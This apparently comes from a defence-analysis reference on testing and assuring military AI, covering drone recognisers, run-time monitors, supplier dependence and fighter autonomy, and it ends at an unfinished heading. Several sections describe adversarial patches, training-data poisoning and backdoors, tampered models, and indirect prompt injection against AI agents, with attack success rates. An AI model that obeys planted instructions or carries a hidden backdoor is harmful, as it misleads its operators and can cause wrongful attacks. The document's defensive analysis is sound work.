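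The simplest weapons sometimes work best under jamming. In January 2024 Ukraine's military command asked for M26 rockets, which have no guidance system to jam. Each rocket scatters small bombs over a wide area, so it can still hit a target when the aim is imprecise, but this also makes it a poor choice near civilians.

Engineers also understand GPS failures better than recogniser failures. They can measure a jammer's power at different distances, calculate where a receiver will lose the signal, and check the result on a range. They have no similar way to calculate which new pattern of net will fool a recogniser. A shell with bad coordinates usually lands near its intended path, but a recogniser that mislabels a civilian car can steer a drone accurately into it.

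### How quickly retraining can restore performance

When Maven failed in Ukraine, the US team gathered more satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the models, sometimes overnight. Detection scores began to recover, but Manson stresses that the whole effort took time, which matters most in the opening days of a war.

A single algorithm may need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At 30 seconds an image, 20 people could label them in a little over four hours. Finding 10,000 images of a disguise that the enemy introduced last week is much harder. If each drone flight produced 20 usable images, a unit would need 500 flights.

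The opponent keeps adapting in the meantime. In a simple model, the recogniser scores 94 per cent for 14 days after each update, which is Patt's estimate of a new weapon's peak. The enemy then finds a countermeasure, and the score stays at 51 per cent until the next update arrives. If the developers take R days to field it, the average score over the whole cycle is

(14 × 94 + R × 51) / (14 + R)

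| Days to field a fix | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 89% |
| 14 | 73% |
| 90 | 57% |

In the model, every update restores the full score. This assumption favours the developers, but a recogniser that waits three months for authorization would still spend most of the war at its lower score.

Patt reported that Ukrainian units with their own programmers had about 50 per cent "efficiency" with their drones, while units that relied on companies to make changes struggled to reach 20 per cent. Units that can program may also have better pilots or more money, so faster updates may explain only part of the gap. Radios in Ukraine lasted about three months before they needed reprogramming or replacement.

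Retraining can therefore restore much of the lost performance if the images, people and connections are available. But it also leaves less time for testing. At 30 flights a day, the 299-flight test would take ten days of the two weeks before the next countermeasure.

DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* predicts that the advantage in future conflicts will go to the side that improves its software most quickly and reliably, and says that the Department must explicitly test its ability to reprogram systems. For the drone, testers could introduce an unfamiliar net without warning, time how long the developers take to deliver a new recogniser, and check it against both the new net and the vehicles the old one recognised.

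## Attacks on the model, its data and its software

Nets and jammers would trouble a human pilot too. An opponent can also exploit weaknesses that come from the way developers build a learned component, or break into the software around it. These attacks differ in what the opponent has to reach:

| Point of attack | What goes wrong | Assurance claim it defeats | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input at the moment of use | A designed pattern or text produces a wrong output | Test scores predict performance in use | Several sensors, training on attacked inputs, certificates for small changes |
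| Training data | The model learns a hidden fault | A model that passes its tests has no serious faults | Records of where data came from, rechecking of labels |
| Model and its suppliers | Someone alters, replaces or withdraws the model | The model in use is the one that passed | Digital signatures, the buyer's own copies, a second supplier |
| Ordinary software | An intruder changes settings, data or results | The drone stays within its limits | Separate compartments, verified code, quick repairs |

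An enemy can paint a pattern on its own tank without any access to the drone. Tampering with training data or software is harder, but it can affect every drone of that type at once.

### Designed inputs and certified robustness

In 2024, Matt Turek of DARPA gave the example of a sticker with a specially designed pattern that could make a recognition system miss a tank or label it a school bus, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Researchers call such a sticker an adversarial patch. It may change the machine's label even when it is plainly visible to people, unlike a camouflage net, which hides the tank from them too.

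Robustness to such changes has an exact definition. Let f(x) be the label a recogniser gives image x, and let d(x, x′) measure how different two images are. The recogniser is robust at x up to a distance ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

A common choice for d is the largest change in any one pixel value. A certificate is a proof that the condition holds for a particular x and ε.

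The two-number recogniser from the start of this reference shows how a certificate works. After one training step its parameters were 0.70 and 0.55, and it gave an object with squareness 0.8 and warmth 0.2 a score of 0.67. Suppose it labels any object that scores above 0.5 as a tank. An opponent who can change each input by at most ε can lower the score by at most 0.70ε + 0.55ε = 1.25ε. The score is 0.17 above the threshold, so the label stays the same for any ε below 0.17/1.25 = 0.136, whatever the attack. For a real recogniser, engineers need verification tools, which scale poorly to large networks.

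An image of a real tank can easily fall outside the certified distance. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the certificate covers changes of up to 8 per pixel. A bright sticker might change some pixels from 40 to 200, a distance of 160, even if it covers only 2 per cent of the picture. Moving the camera slightly can change pixels by as much at the edge of a dark tank on pale sand. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes an evaluation for DARPA in which the organisers put no limit on how much an attacker could change the pixels inside a patch.

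Engineers can measure the distance between images differently, such as by the share of the image that changes, and certify the recogniser against any pattern covering up to 2 per cent. That would include many stickers, but a sticker fills more of the image as the drone gets closer and may exceed the limit. If a patch has already made the recogniser label an image as a school bus, a certificate for that image would only confirm that slightly different images get the same wrong label.

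### Patches on real objects

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) measured how much of a patch's effect survives printing. The team designed 60 patches to make three object detectors report objects that weren't there, such as an apple or a person. Twenty volunteers then took 1,011 photographs of the printed patches in public places. When the designers had full access to the detector, it reported the intended false object 23 to 50 per cent of the time with patches pasted into digital images, and 3 to 17 per cent of the time in the photographs.

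Causing a false detection of any kind was easier. The photographed patches did this 20 to 43 per cent of the time on the detectors they were meant for, which might be enough for an enemy who only wants to waste a drone's time. Larger patches also worked better. On one detector, small patches produced the intended object in 15 per cent of 333 photographs, while patches filling 10 to 20 per cent of the picture did so in all nine.

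*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes an attempt to hide a moving vehicle from three detection models. The researchers fixed patterned patches to a Jeep and placed others along its route, while a drone filmed from up to 400 feet. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the models. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell almost to zero. On the real Jeep, the patches disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

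The example drone is specified to fly at 50 to 150 metres, so these patches would probably not have affected its search. In an attack at 25 metres a second, it would be within 30 metres for little more than a second. This 30-metre limit would be different for another camera or patch. A sharper camera should improve recognition, but it would also resolve the pattern from higher up.

#### How much the attacker needs to know

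Sceptics point out that laboratory attackers often have a copy of the model, which an enemy would have to steal. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters on a simple network that sorted small pictures into ten categories with 73 per cent accuracy. An attacker with full knowledge of the network cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker who had to guess the design and collect separate training data still cut it to 18 per cent. Keeping the model secret therefore gave little protection in this test. However, the attacker could alter every pixel, which a tank crew can't do.

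A better reason for scepticism is that these attacks are physically difficult. An enemy doesn't know from what angle or height, or in what light, a drone will see its tank. A camouflage net is also cheaper than a specially designed pattern, and it fools people too. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Department than academic research implies. They left decoys, which are meant to cause false alarms, for later work.

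They calculated that if a patch worked on 99 per cent of video frames, the software would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. That is right on average at 30 frames a second, but the argument is too optimistic because the correct identifications may come in clusters. If the patch works whenever the drone is south of the vehicle, the drone could fly a whole pass from the south without one correct label.

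### GARD and how long defences last

DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) looked for defences against broad classes of attack, because most existing defences worked only against particular attacks. DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's main products, which include a testbed called Armory for repeating the same attacks against different defences, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, and the APRICOT photographs. The Department requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, its last year, and DARPA passed some of the tools to the Department's AI office.

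Turek called GARD's defences "state-of-the-art", but DARPA's summary gives no overall success rate. A program office can use the tools to attack its own recogniser, but it cannot assume that they will protect the recogniser from an enemy's attacks.

Many defences have failed against attacks designed specifically for them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) designed such attacks for thirteen published defences and bypassed them. *Ares* (2022) set up a wargame between automated attackers and defenders, and the attacker always won. Training the model on attacked images, one of the best defences then available, slowed the attacker only slightly.

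Retraining can still help after defenders notice an attack. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, metal reflectors on vehicles lowered a radar recogniser's precision score from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining on images that included the reflectors raised the score to 56 per cent. However, the defenders knew exactly which attack to train against, while a unit whose jammed drones don't come back may not know that there was an attack.

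#### Instructions hidden in text

Distance and bad light help protect an image recogniser from attack, but digital text reaches a language model exactly as its author wrote it. In indirect prompt injection, an opponent puts instructions into a document or database that an AI agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An agent that summarises captured documents would be an obvious target.

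*CausalArmor* (2026) tested defences against an attacker who could read the conversation and change the database in response. Without a defence, 88.9 per cent of attacks on an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded. The researchers' own guard cut this to 3.7 per cent, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 73.6 to 71.0 per cent. A rival filter stopped nearly as many attacks, but with it the agent completed only 55.1 per cent of tasks.

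This is a large improvement, but the reported test shows only that the attacker adapted to the conversation, not that it also adapted to the guard. Even a 3.7 per cent success rate may be too high. An opponent who could make 20 independent attempts would have about a 53 per cent chance (1 − 0.963²⁰) of succeeding at least once. That risk is much more acceptable for an agent that can only draft a summary than for one that can send orders.

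### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, an opponent tampers with pictures or labels before an image recogniser is trained on them. This may make the recogniser worse in general or give it a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when a picture contains a chosen mark. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes an experiment in which a recogniser misread a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if the sign had a yellow square on it. Other researchers have planted backdoors by changing only the labels.

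A mark painted on a tank's roof might make the drone's recogniser label the tank "civilian car". No vehicle would carry the mark until the enemy chose to use it, so the recogniser could pass 299 test flights without showing the fault, and more flights of the same kind would not reveal it.

The developers have a better chance of finding the poison in the data. Suppose an opponent has mislabelled 50 of 10,000 training pictures, and reviewers recheck 500 at random. They have about a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 50, and would see two or three on average. But if honest labellers mislabel 1 per cent of pictures, the sample would also contain about five innocent errors. To detect the attack, the reviewers would have to notice that a few of the mislabelled pictures showed tanks with the same mark.

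Few organisations can afford to collect and label all their own pictures, so many use public or purchased collections. Records of who took and labelled each picture make tampering easier to trace. Retraining on pictures from the front is also a risk, because the enemy partly controls what the drone films. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) warns of "boiling frog" attacks on systems that keep learning what is normal, in which the opponent changes its behaviour so gradually that the system comes to accept it. People label the drone's pictures before retraining, so the enemy would have to mislead the labellers too.

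Poisoning is also less reliable than laboratory demonstrations suggest. An attacker usually can't control how the developers train the model, and Shipp and colleagues noted that simple changes to the training procedure could make poisoned examples stop working. It is unknown how often poisoning would succeed against a military program. Poisoning still deserves attention because one success could affect the whole fleet and the usual tests wouldn't reveal it.

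### Tampered models and the software around them

Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained. In early 2024, security researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and others were still turning up a year later. These files hid ordinary malicious code that could run when someone opened them. Smith and Ingram recommend testing models on an isolated computer and using digital signatures, which show whether a file has changed since its supplier signed it. A signature does not help if the file was already unsafe when the supplier signed it.

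To fit a recogniser onto a small drone, engineers may compress it by storing its parameters with less precision. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but badly after compression. Testers who examine only the full-precision version on the developers' computers would miss this, so they need to attack and measure the compressed version that runs on the drone.

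An intruder who can change files on the drone has simpler options than poisoning. Suppose the drone may attack only if the recogniser's confidence is above 80 per cent, and this threshold is stored in a settings file. Changing it to 30 per cent could lead to many more mistaken attacks without any change to the recogniser. Comparing the drone's files with the approved versions before take-off would catch this, provided the comparison includes settings as well as code.

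Smith and Ingram argue that attacks through ordinary software are often more practical than mathematical attacks on a model, if the attacker can get into the system. This supports the sceptics' doubts about patches, but the Department still has reason to worry, because an attacker may be able to get in through the drone's radio, its maintenance laptop or its software suppliers.

The Department's testers therefore also ask what happens after a break-in. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) describes guidance that aims to keep the mission going even if an intruder compromises the system. An invented example about emergency vehicles rates an attack through the equipment's suppliers as highly feasible, and one through its USB ports as impossible because they are disabled and glued shut. For the drone, testers might let a colleague playing the intruder control the recogniser and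 see whether the flight controller still prevents a weapon release outside the marked area.

### Red teams and SABER

A red team plays the enemy to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) sets out a method for red teaming at Sandia National Laboratories. The team examines the software that supports the model, the model's performance on unfamiliar data, and its resistance to deliberate attacks. The team should be independent of the developers so that its members can report bad news without risking their careers.

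Smith and colleagues rate access to the training and test data as critical for judging performance and resistance to attack. Contractors often own both sets of data. A team without this access can still attack the finished drone, but its report should state which risks it could not assess. A buyer who wants a thorough assessment has to write the access into the contract before development starts. Smith and colleagues give no results from using their method on a weapon, so their work does not show how vulnerable fielded systems are.

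DARPA set up Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a successor to GARD, to investigate the operational security risks of military AI, which "remain largely unknown" according to DARPA's *SABER*. Researchers had demonstrated most attacks in laboratories, often with full access to the model, so neither their alarming results nor the sceptics' reassurance had been tested in the field.

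SABER is building a red team that combines attacks on models with electronic and cyber attacks. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected sensors, data links and the surroundings. Bastian had made a similar complaint in 2020 as one of Shipp's co-authors.

The plan has four stages over 24 months:

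1. Officials spend four months planning the experiments.
2. The red team attacks self-driving ground vehicles in four exercises over nine months.
3. It repeats the work with drones.
4. Staff write up the tactics and lessons.

Some of the design addresses the sceptics' objections. The organisers give the red team different amounts of information about the target, to measure how much inside knowledge helps. The team also has to deal with several sensors, such as a drone's colour and thermal cameras, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). A painted pattern that confuses the colour camera may not show up on the thermal one.

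No exercise results appear to be public. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the project in February 2026. If the 24 months began then, the drone exercises would take place mostly in 2027, after the Department has bought tens of thousands more drones.

### Dependence on suppliers

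A supplier can undermine a tested system without tampering with it. If the supplier updates a model on its own servers, the Department's test results describe an older version. If it withdraws the model, units have to switch to another that may fail at different tasks. It can also restrict what its customers do with the model.

The Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 because of restrictions of this kind. The Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic kept its bans on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, argues in his half of *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Horowitz, that the dispute raises the questions of who controls a system once it is in use and what it may lawfully do.

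In the Department's favor, commanders, unlike companies, answer for their decisions through a chain of command that leads to an elected president. Contract terms can also be unclear in combat. A planner might have to ask a supplier's lawyers whether a drone that follows a tank chosen by a person counts as fully autonomous. The Department also has good reason to insist that no supplier can disable or change a system in the field without the Department's approval. A presidential memorandum included this demand in June.

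In Anthropic's favor, a company can ordinarily choose what it sells and on what terms, and a developer may know better than its customers where a model fails. "Lawful" is also a weak limit if the government that wants to use the model interprets the law itself. A lawful use can also be unreliable. Nobody could test an armed drone enough to show that it attacks the wrong vehicle less than once in a million encounters, so a ban on such uses has a safety rationale even where the law permits them.

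The two limits were open contract terms, which are very different from a hidden fault in a supplier's software. But the Department did depend on Claude, because it had been the only frontier model on its classified networks. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, questioned how the country would benefit from losing a leading AI company's technology. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits, which would give suppliers and commanders the same rule.

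Since 1 May the Department has had eight frontier suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks, so a dispute with one company should now do less damage. But if each supplier released a new model every three months, testers would have to examine 32 models a year, or one every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry found that the Department had not expanded its evaluation staff and facilities to match. The suppliers' models may also share weaknesses if the companies train them on the same public data.

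A supplier of the jammed drone's recogniser couldn't withdraw it during a flight, because the drone carries its own copy, but the supplier could stop retraining it. After the enemy's next countermeasure lowered the recogniser's score, the score would stay low until another company took over the retraining. That company could do so only if the Department owned the training pictures or had the right to pass them on.

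### AI that finds flaws in old software

AI models can now read large amounts of code and find exploitable flaws much faster than human reviewers. This matters especially for weapons whose software has never faced a capable attacker, because easily found bugs may have survived in it for decades. Such software has been protected partly by the time and skill needed to study it, both of which AI reduces.

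An enemy still needs a copy of the program and a way to reach the system running it. A missile in a sealed container is hard to attack, and its code may be secret. But armies capture crashed drones and unexploded missiles, and much military software includes components that anyone can examine.

The Department can search its own software for flaws before an enemy does, often using the source code, which is easier to analyse than a program extracted from a captured weapon. It would have to be very thorough. Suppose an old radio program has 40 exploitable flaws, and the Department finds and repairs 30. If an enemy finds ten of the 40 at random, there is only a 3.5 per cent chance that the Department has repaired all ten. That chance is higher if both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws.

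Finding flaws faster also helps an attacker more than a defender whose repairs are slow. If finding a flaw takes 60 days and testing, authorizing and installing the repair takes 180, the defender needs 240 days in total. Cutting the search to one day reduces that total by only about a quarter, to 181 days, but makes the attacker's search 60 times faster. AI can write repairs too, but someone must check that they don't break existing functions. That is difficult for an old weapon if its specification is lost or the contractor has scrapped the test equipment.

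The Army's Project Griffin aims to defend its networks with AI agents that read data from network sensors and respond to intruders automatically. An Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) warned that vulnerable agents would give adversaries something new to attack. An agent with permission to shut down connections could do serious damage if text planted by an intruder misled it.

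In old weapons, the Department could first repair the code that reads radio messages, navigation signals and maintenance files, because an attacker has to go through one of these inputs to reach anything else. Where it can't repair that code soon, it could disconnect functions that units no longer use, so that an enemy can't exploit their flaws, including those nobody has found.

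## Limits enforced during operation: monitors, fallbacks and human supervision

A buyer who cannot show by proof or testing that the drone's recogniser is reliable enough can still limit the harm its errors cause. One way is to let a small program that engineers have proved correct override the complex recogniser.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. Engineers have proved the slow one correct, but the fast one is too complicated to verify. The computer runs the fast program first, with a time limit, and lets it reorder the items but not add, remove or change any. A checker then goes through the result once to confirm that the items are in order. If they are not, or if time has run out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if the fast program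 is full of bugs. This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

### The Simplex arrangement

An aircraft cannot undo a bad manoeuvre and start again. The Simplex architecture, which Sha helped to develop, therefore checks whether the aircraft could still recover after carrying out a command, not whether the command was the best one. On the drone it would work like this:

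1. The complex controller, which includes the recogniser, proposes a command, such as a turn towards a vehicle.
2. A run-time monitor, a simple and separately checked program, predicts where that command would take the drone in the next fraction of a second.
3. Starting from that point, the monitor simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a hard turn away from a boundary.
4. If the simulated manoeuvre stays within every limit, the drone carries out the proposed command.
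5. If it does not, a switch hands control to the backup controller, which flies the manoeuvre.
6. The backup controller keeps control until the drone meets a release condition, such as heading away from the boundary.

The drone repeats this cycle many times a second. It only enters positions from which the backup manoeuvre works, so the manoeuvre is always available. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that this guarantee does not depend on the complex controller, so engineers need not repeat the proof when that controller changes. This is a large advantage for a recogniser that developers retrain every month.

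The monitor has to act before the drone reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling toward a wall at 100 miles an hour, which can no longer stop in time when it is two feet away.

Engineers still have to verify the simple parts. According to Sha, they must show that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup controller, and that both always run on time. A verified microkernel could isolate them from the complex software. The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses rules developed for the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one could handle.

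### The drone's boundary and minimum height

Suppose the drone has fixed wings and must not cross a straight boundary. Its backup manoeuvre is a level turn. At speed v and bank angle φ, the radius of the turn is

R = v²/(g tan φ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 25 metres a second and a 45-degree bank, R is about 64 metres. If the drone needs t seconds to react and roll into the turn, approaches the boundary at angle α, and may be wrong about its position by e metres, the monitor must act at a distance of

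d = vt sin α + R(1 − cos α) + e

With a one-second reaction and a ten-metre position error, a drone flying straight at the boundary must start its escape 99 metres away:

| Situation | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| 25 m/s, straight at the boundary | 99 m |
| 25 m/s, at 30 degrees to the boundary | 31 m |
| 25 m/s, straight at the boundary, with a 10 m/s tailwind | 154 m |
| 50 m/s, straight at the boundary | 315 m |

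Doubling the speed more than triples the distance, because the turn radius grows with the square of the speed.

The minimum height works similarly. If the drone must stay above 50 metres and is descending at 10 metres a second, it loses 10 metres in the one second it takes to react. Pulling up at 5 metres per second squared takes another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. If the height reading could be off by five metres, the monitor must act at 75 metres.

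A monitor that used 99 metres for every approach would be simple to check, but in a corridor 400 metres wide it would leave the drone only the middle 202 metres. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off in Simplex designs generally, where safe regions that engineers fix in advance are easy to check during operation but tend to be too cautious.

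Limits can also conflict. A drone that banks at 45 degrees needs 1.41 times its normal lift to hold altitude, which leaves less lift for pulling up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might avoid the ground and then cross a boundary. A single program that considers both limits could find a better escape maneuver, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

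### Ground-collision avoidance on fighters

The best evidence that monitors work in service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. Here, the complex controller being monitored is the human pilot. The system continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

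In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. The U.S. Air Force reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure on 103 test flights. If these recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, they would show with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than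 0.18 per cent of the time. Test pilots set up the recoveries, so the failure rate in real emergencies could be higher.

#### Why avoiding collisions came third

The developers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. A monitor that intervenes too often may therefore provide no protection, because its users have turned it off.

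To avoid this, the developers measured when pilots themselves would pull up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 modified to fly under the control of experimental software. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, it flew with learned controllers trained for dogfighting in billions of simulations. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. DefenseScoop dates these flights to between December 2022 and September 2023, but Air & Space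 Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 before the dogfights, so there may have been more than 21 flights in total.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, a distance they would cover in about 1.1 seconds. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the learned controller with an independent switch, but they never had to during the dogfights or, according to the programme manager, in the earlier flights.

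Kohler describes this as proof that non-deterministic AI can be used safely in aerospace, but the flights support a narrower conclusion, that a team can test fast-changing learned software on a fighter if it has an independent way to take control. AFRL credits the aircraft's safety system with letting testers fly updated controllers again within hours. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software, their success would show with 95 per cent confidence only that pilots would have to intervene on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights. In fact, the team sometimes changed the software within a day, according to Breaking Defense.

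Officials have not said who won the live dogfights. Defense One (2024) quoted the programme manager as saying that the purpose was to show a way to test such software safely. In simulation the software had consistently beaten human pilots, but the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. The team added these rules before the live dogfights.

#### From simulated inputs to real sensors

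*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that work on the X-62A did not yet involve real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The Air Force has since begun testing the aircraft with real sensors. In April 2026 the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Its software had also evaded a simulated missile in late 2025, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). Published accounts of the intercepts do not mention jamming or decoys, so the intercepts are weak evidence of how the software would perform in a contested environment.

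*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights of the same aircraft in September 2024, during which a monitor enforced a boundary, height limits and acceleration limits. The monitor mixed the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft approached a limit, rather than switching abruptly from one to the other. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits at 14 test points. The aircraft stayed within the boundary and height limits every time, but exceeded the acceleration limit by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the engineers had modelled.

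The learned controllers did not fly in those tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had earlier used a similar monitor to supervise a neural network in simulation. In April 2026 the Air Force flight-tested an outside developer's autonomous software on the X-62A, together with improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no figures for how often the rules intervened or failed.

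#### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force wants to use these lessons for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, whose first two prototypes flew in August and October 2025. Hodges reports in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* that, in a separate training exercise, an F-16 pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyries. The exercise shows that a fighter pilot can direct such aircraft in training, but gives little evidence of how they behave when the pilot is busy or out of contact.

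An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot on board, so its monitor must do that pilot's job, including in situations that nobody thought to write a limit for. The X-62A's record with two experienced test pilots in the cockpit therefore does not directly apply to uncrewed aircraft.

### What the method needs in combat

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends run-time assurance, its name for this approach, as a method for carrying out tests. A test range suits it well, because the limits are clear, nobody interferes with the sensors and an aircraft can always go home. In general, a monitor needs:

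- a limit that someone can write down exactly
- sensors that report correctly whether the limit is near
- enough time to switch to the backup
- a safe state that the backup can reach.

#### A limit that stays right

A boundary is easy to write as coordinates, but the right coordinates may change while the drone is out of contact. If a friendly unit advances into the marked area, the monitor will keep permitting attacks there. A drone that attacks by diving into its target must go below the minimum height of 50 metres, so the software needs a rule for switching that limit off. Any fault that wrongly triggers the rule removes the protection.

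#### Sensors under attack

Auto GCAS depends on GPS and digital terrain data, according to AFRL. The boundary monitor also needs the drone's position, and false satellite signals can shift the reported position by hundreds of metres. Engineers can program the monitor to reject implausible jumps, but a patient opponent can shift the position gradually. A sideways drift of 1 metre a second produces an error of 300 metres after five minutes.

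Comparing GPS with inertial navigation catches some of these attacks. But a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the inertial system's measured acceleration would put its position off by 450 metres after five minutes, so a disagreement of 300 metres would not show which system was wrong. A camera that compares the ground with a stored map would help if the ground has recognisable features and smoke or cloud does not hide them.

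An opponent can also exploit the monitor by sending false signals that make the drone appear to be near its boundary. The drone will then turn back, and the opponent has stopped it without shooting at it. A wider safety margin makes this easier.

A monitor's best response to a sensor failure depends on whether a pilot is on board. Auto GCAS does not begin a recovery if a system it relies on has failed, because a false manoeuvre could kill the pilot, who can still fly the aircraft without the system. The jammed drone has nobody who can take over, so its designers might prefer it to abandon the attack whenever its position is in doubt.

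#### Time to turn away

The drone needs about five seconds to react and complete a right-angled turn, and it moves 89 metres forward in that time. Two seconds before it hits a vehicle, it is 50 metres away. After a one-second reaction, it has 25 metres left to turn and would miss the vehicle by about 5 metres. If the charge still goes off, that may not be far enough to save the people in a civilian car. A monitor for the final approach would therefore also need a way to disarm the weapon.

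#### Somewhere safe to go

As a fallback, a self-driving car can usually stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles. On a battlefield, however, a circling drone is an easy target, the enemy may recover the software from one that lands, and one that flies straight home may reveal where its operators are. None of these outcomes is as bad as attacking the wrong vehicle, so the fallback still makes sense for protecting civilians, but it may prevent the unit from completing its mission.

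Most monitors do not take this into account. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that they mainly protect the vehicle, for example from collisions. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves enough of the vehicle's budget to complete the remaining checkpoints while avoiding restricted regions. For the drone, such a monitor could block a detour that would use up the battery needed to reach the target area. A commander would still have to decide beforehand whether reaching the target was worth the risk.

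### Why a wrong target is harder to catch

A monitor can check the drone's position by comparing two sets of coordinates. To check whether a vehicle is a tank, it would have to recognise tanks itself. Like the recogniser it was checking, it would have no specification and no proof, and it might make the same mistakes. In Sha's sorting example, checking an answer is easier than finding it, but nobody has found a similarly easy check for the identity of a vehicle.

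Simple checks can still rule out some errors. A vehicle moving at 120 kilometres an hour is almost certainly not a tank, and neither is one three metres long. A rule could also cancel the attack if the recogniser changes its label during the approach. None of these checks would prevent an attack on a slow excavator that the recogniser consistently labelled a tank.

Boundaries reduce the harm from such errors without detecting them. Suppose the recogniser mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for enemy ones. It would make two such mistakes on average in an area with 200 civilian vehicles, but only 0.1 in an area with ten. A tighter boundary can therefore reduce wrongful attacks by a factor of 20 without improving the recogniser. This works only if someone knows where civilians are, and that information can be badly wrong, as the out-of-date map entry for the school in Minab shows.

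### The human supervisor's own errors

A person can sometimes spot a wrong label that no written rule would catch. But people also make mistakes, and seeing a machine's answer first changes which mistakes they make.

#### Patriot in 2003

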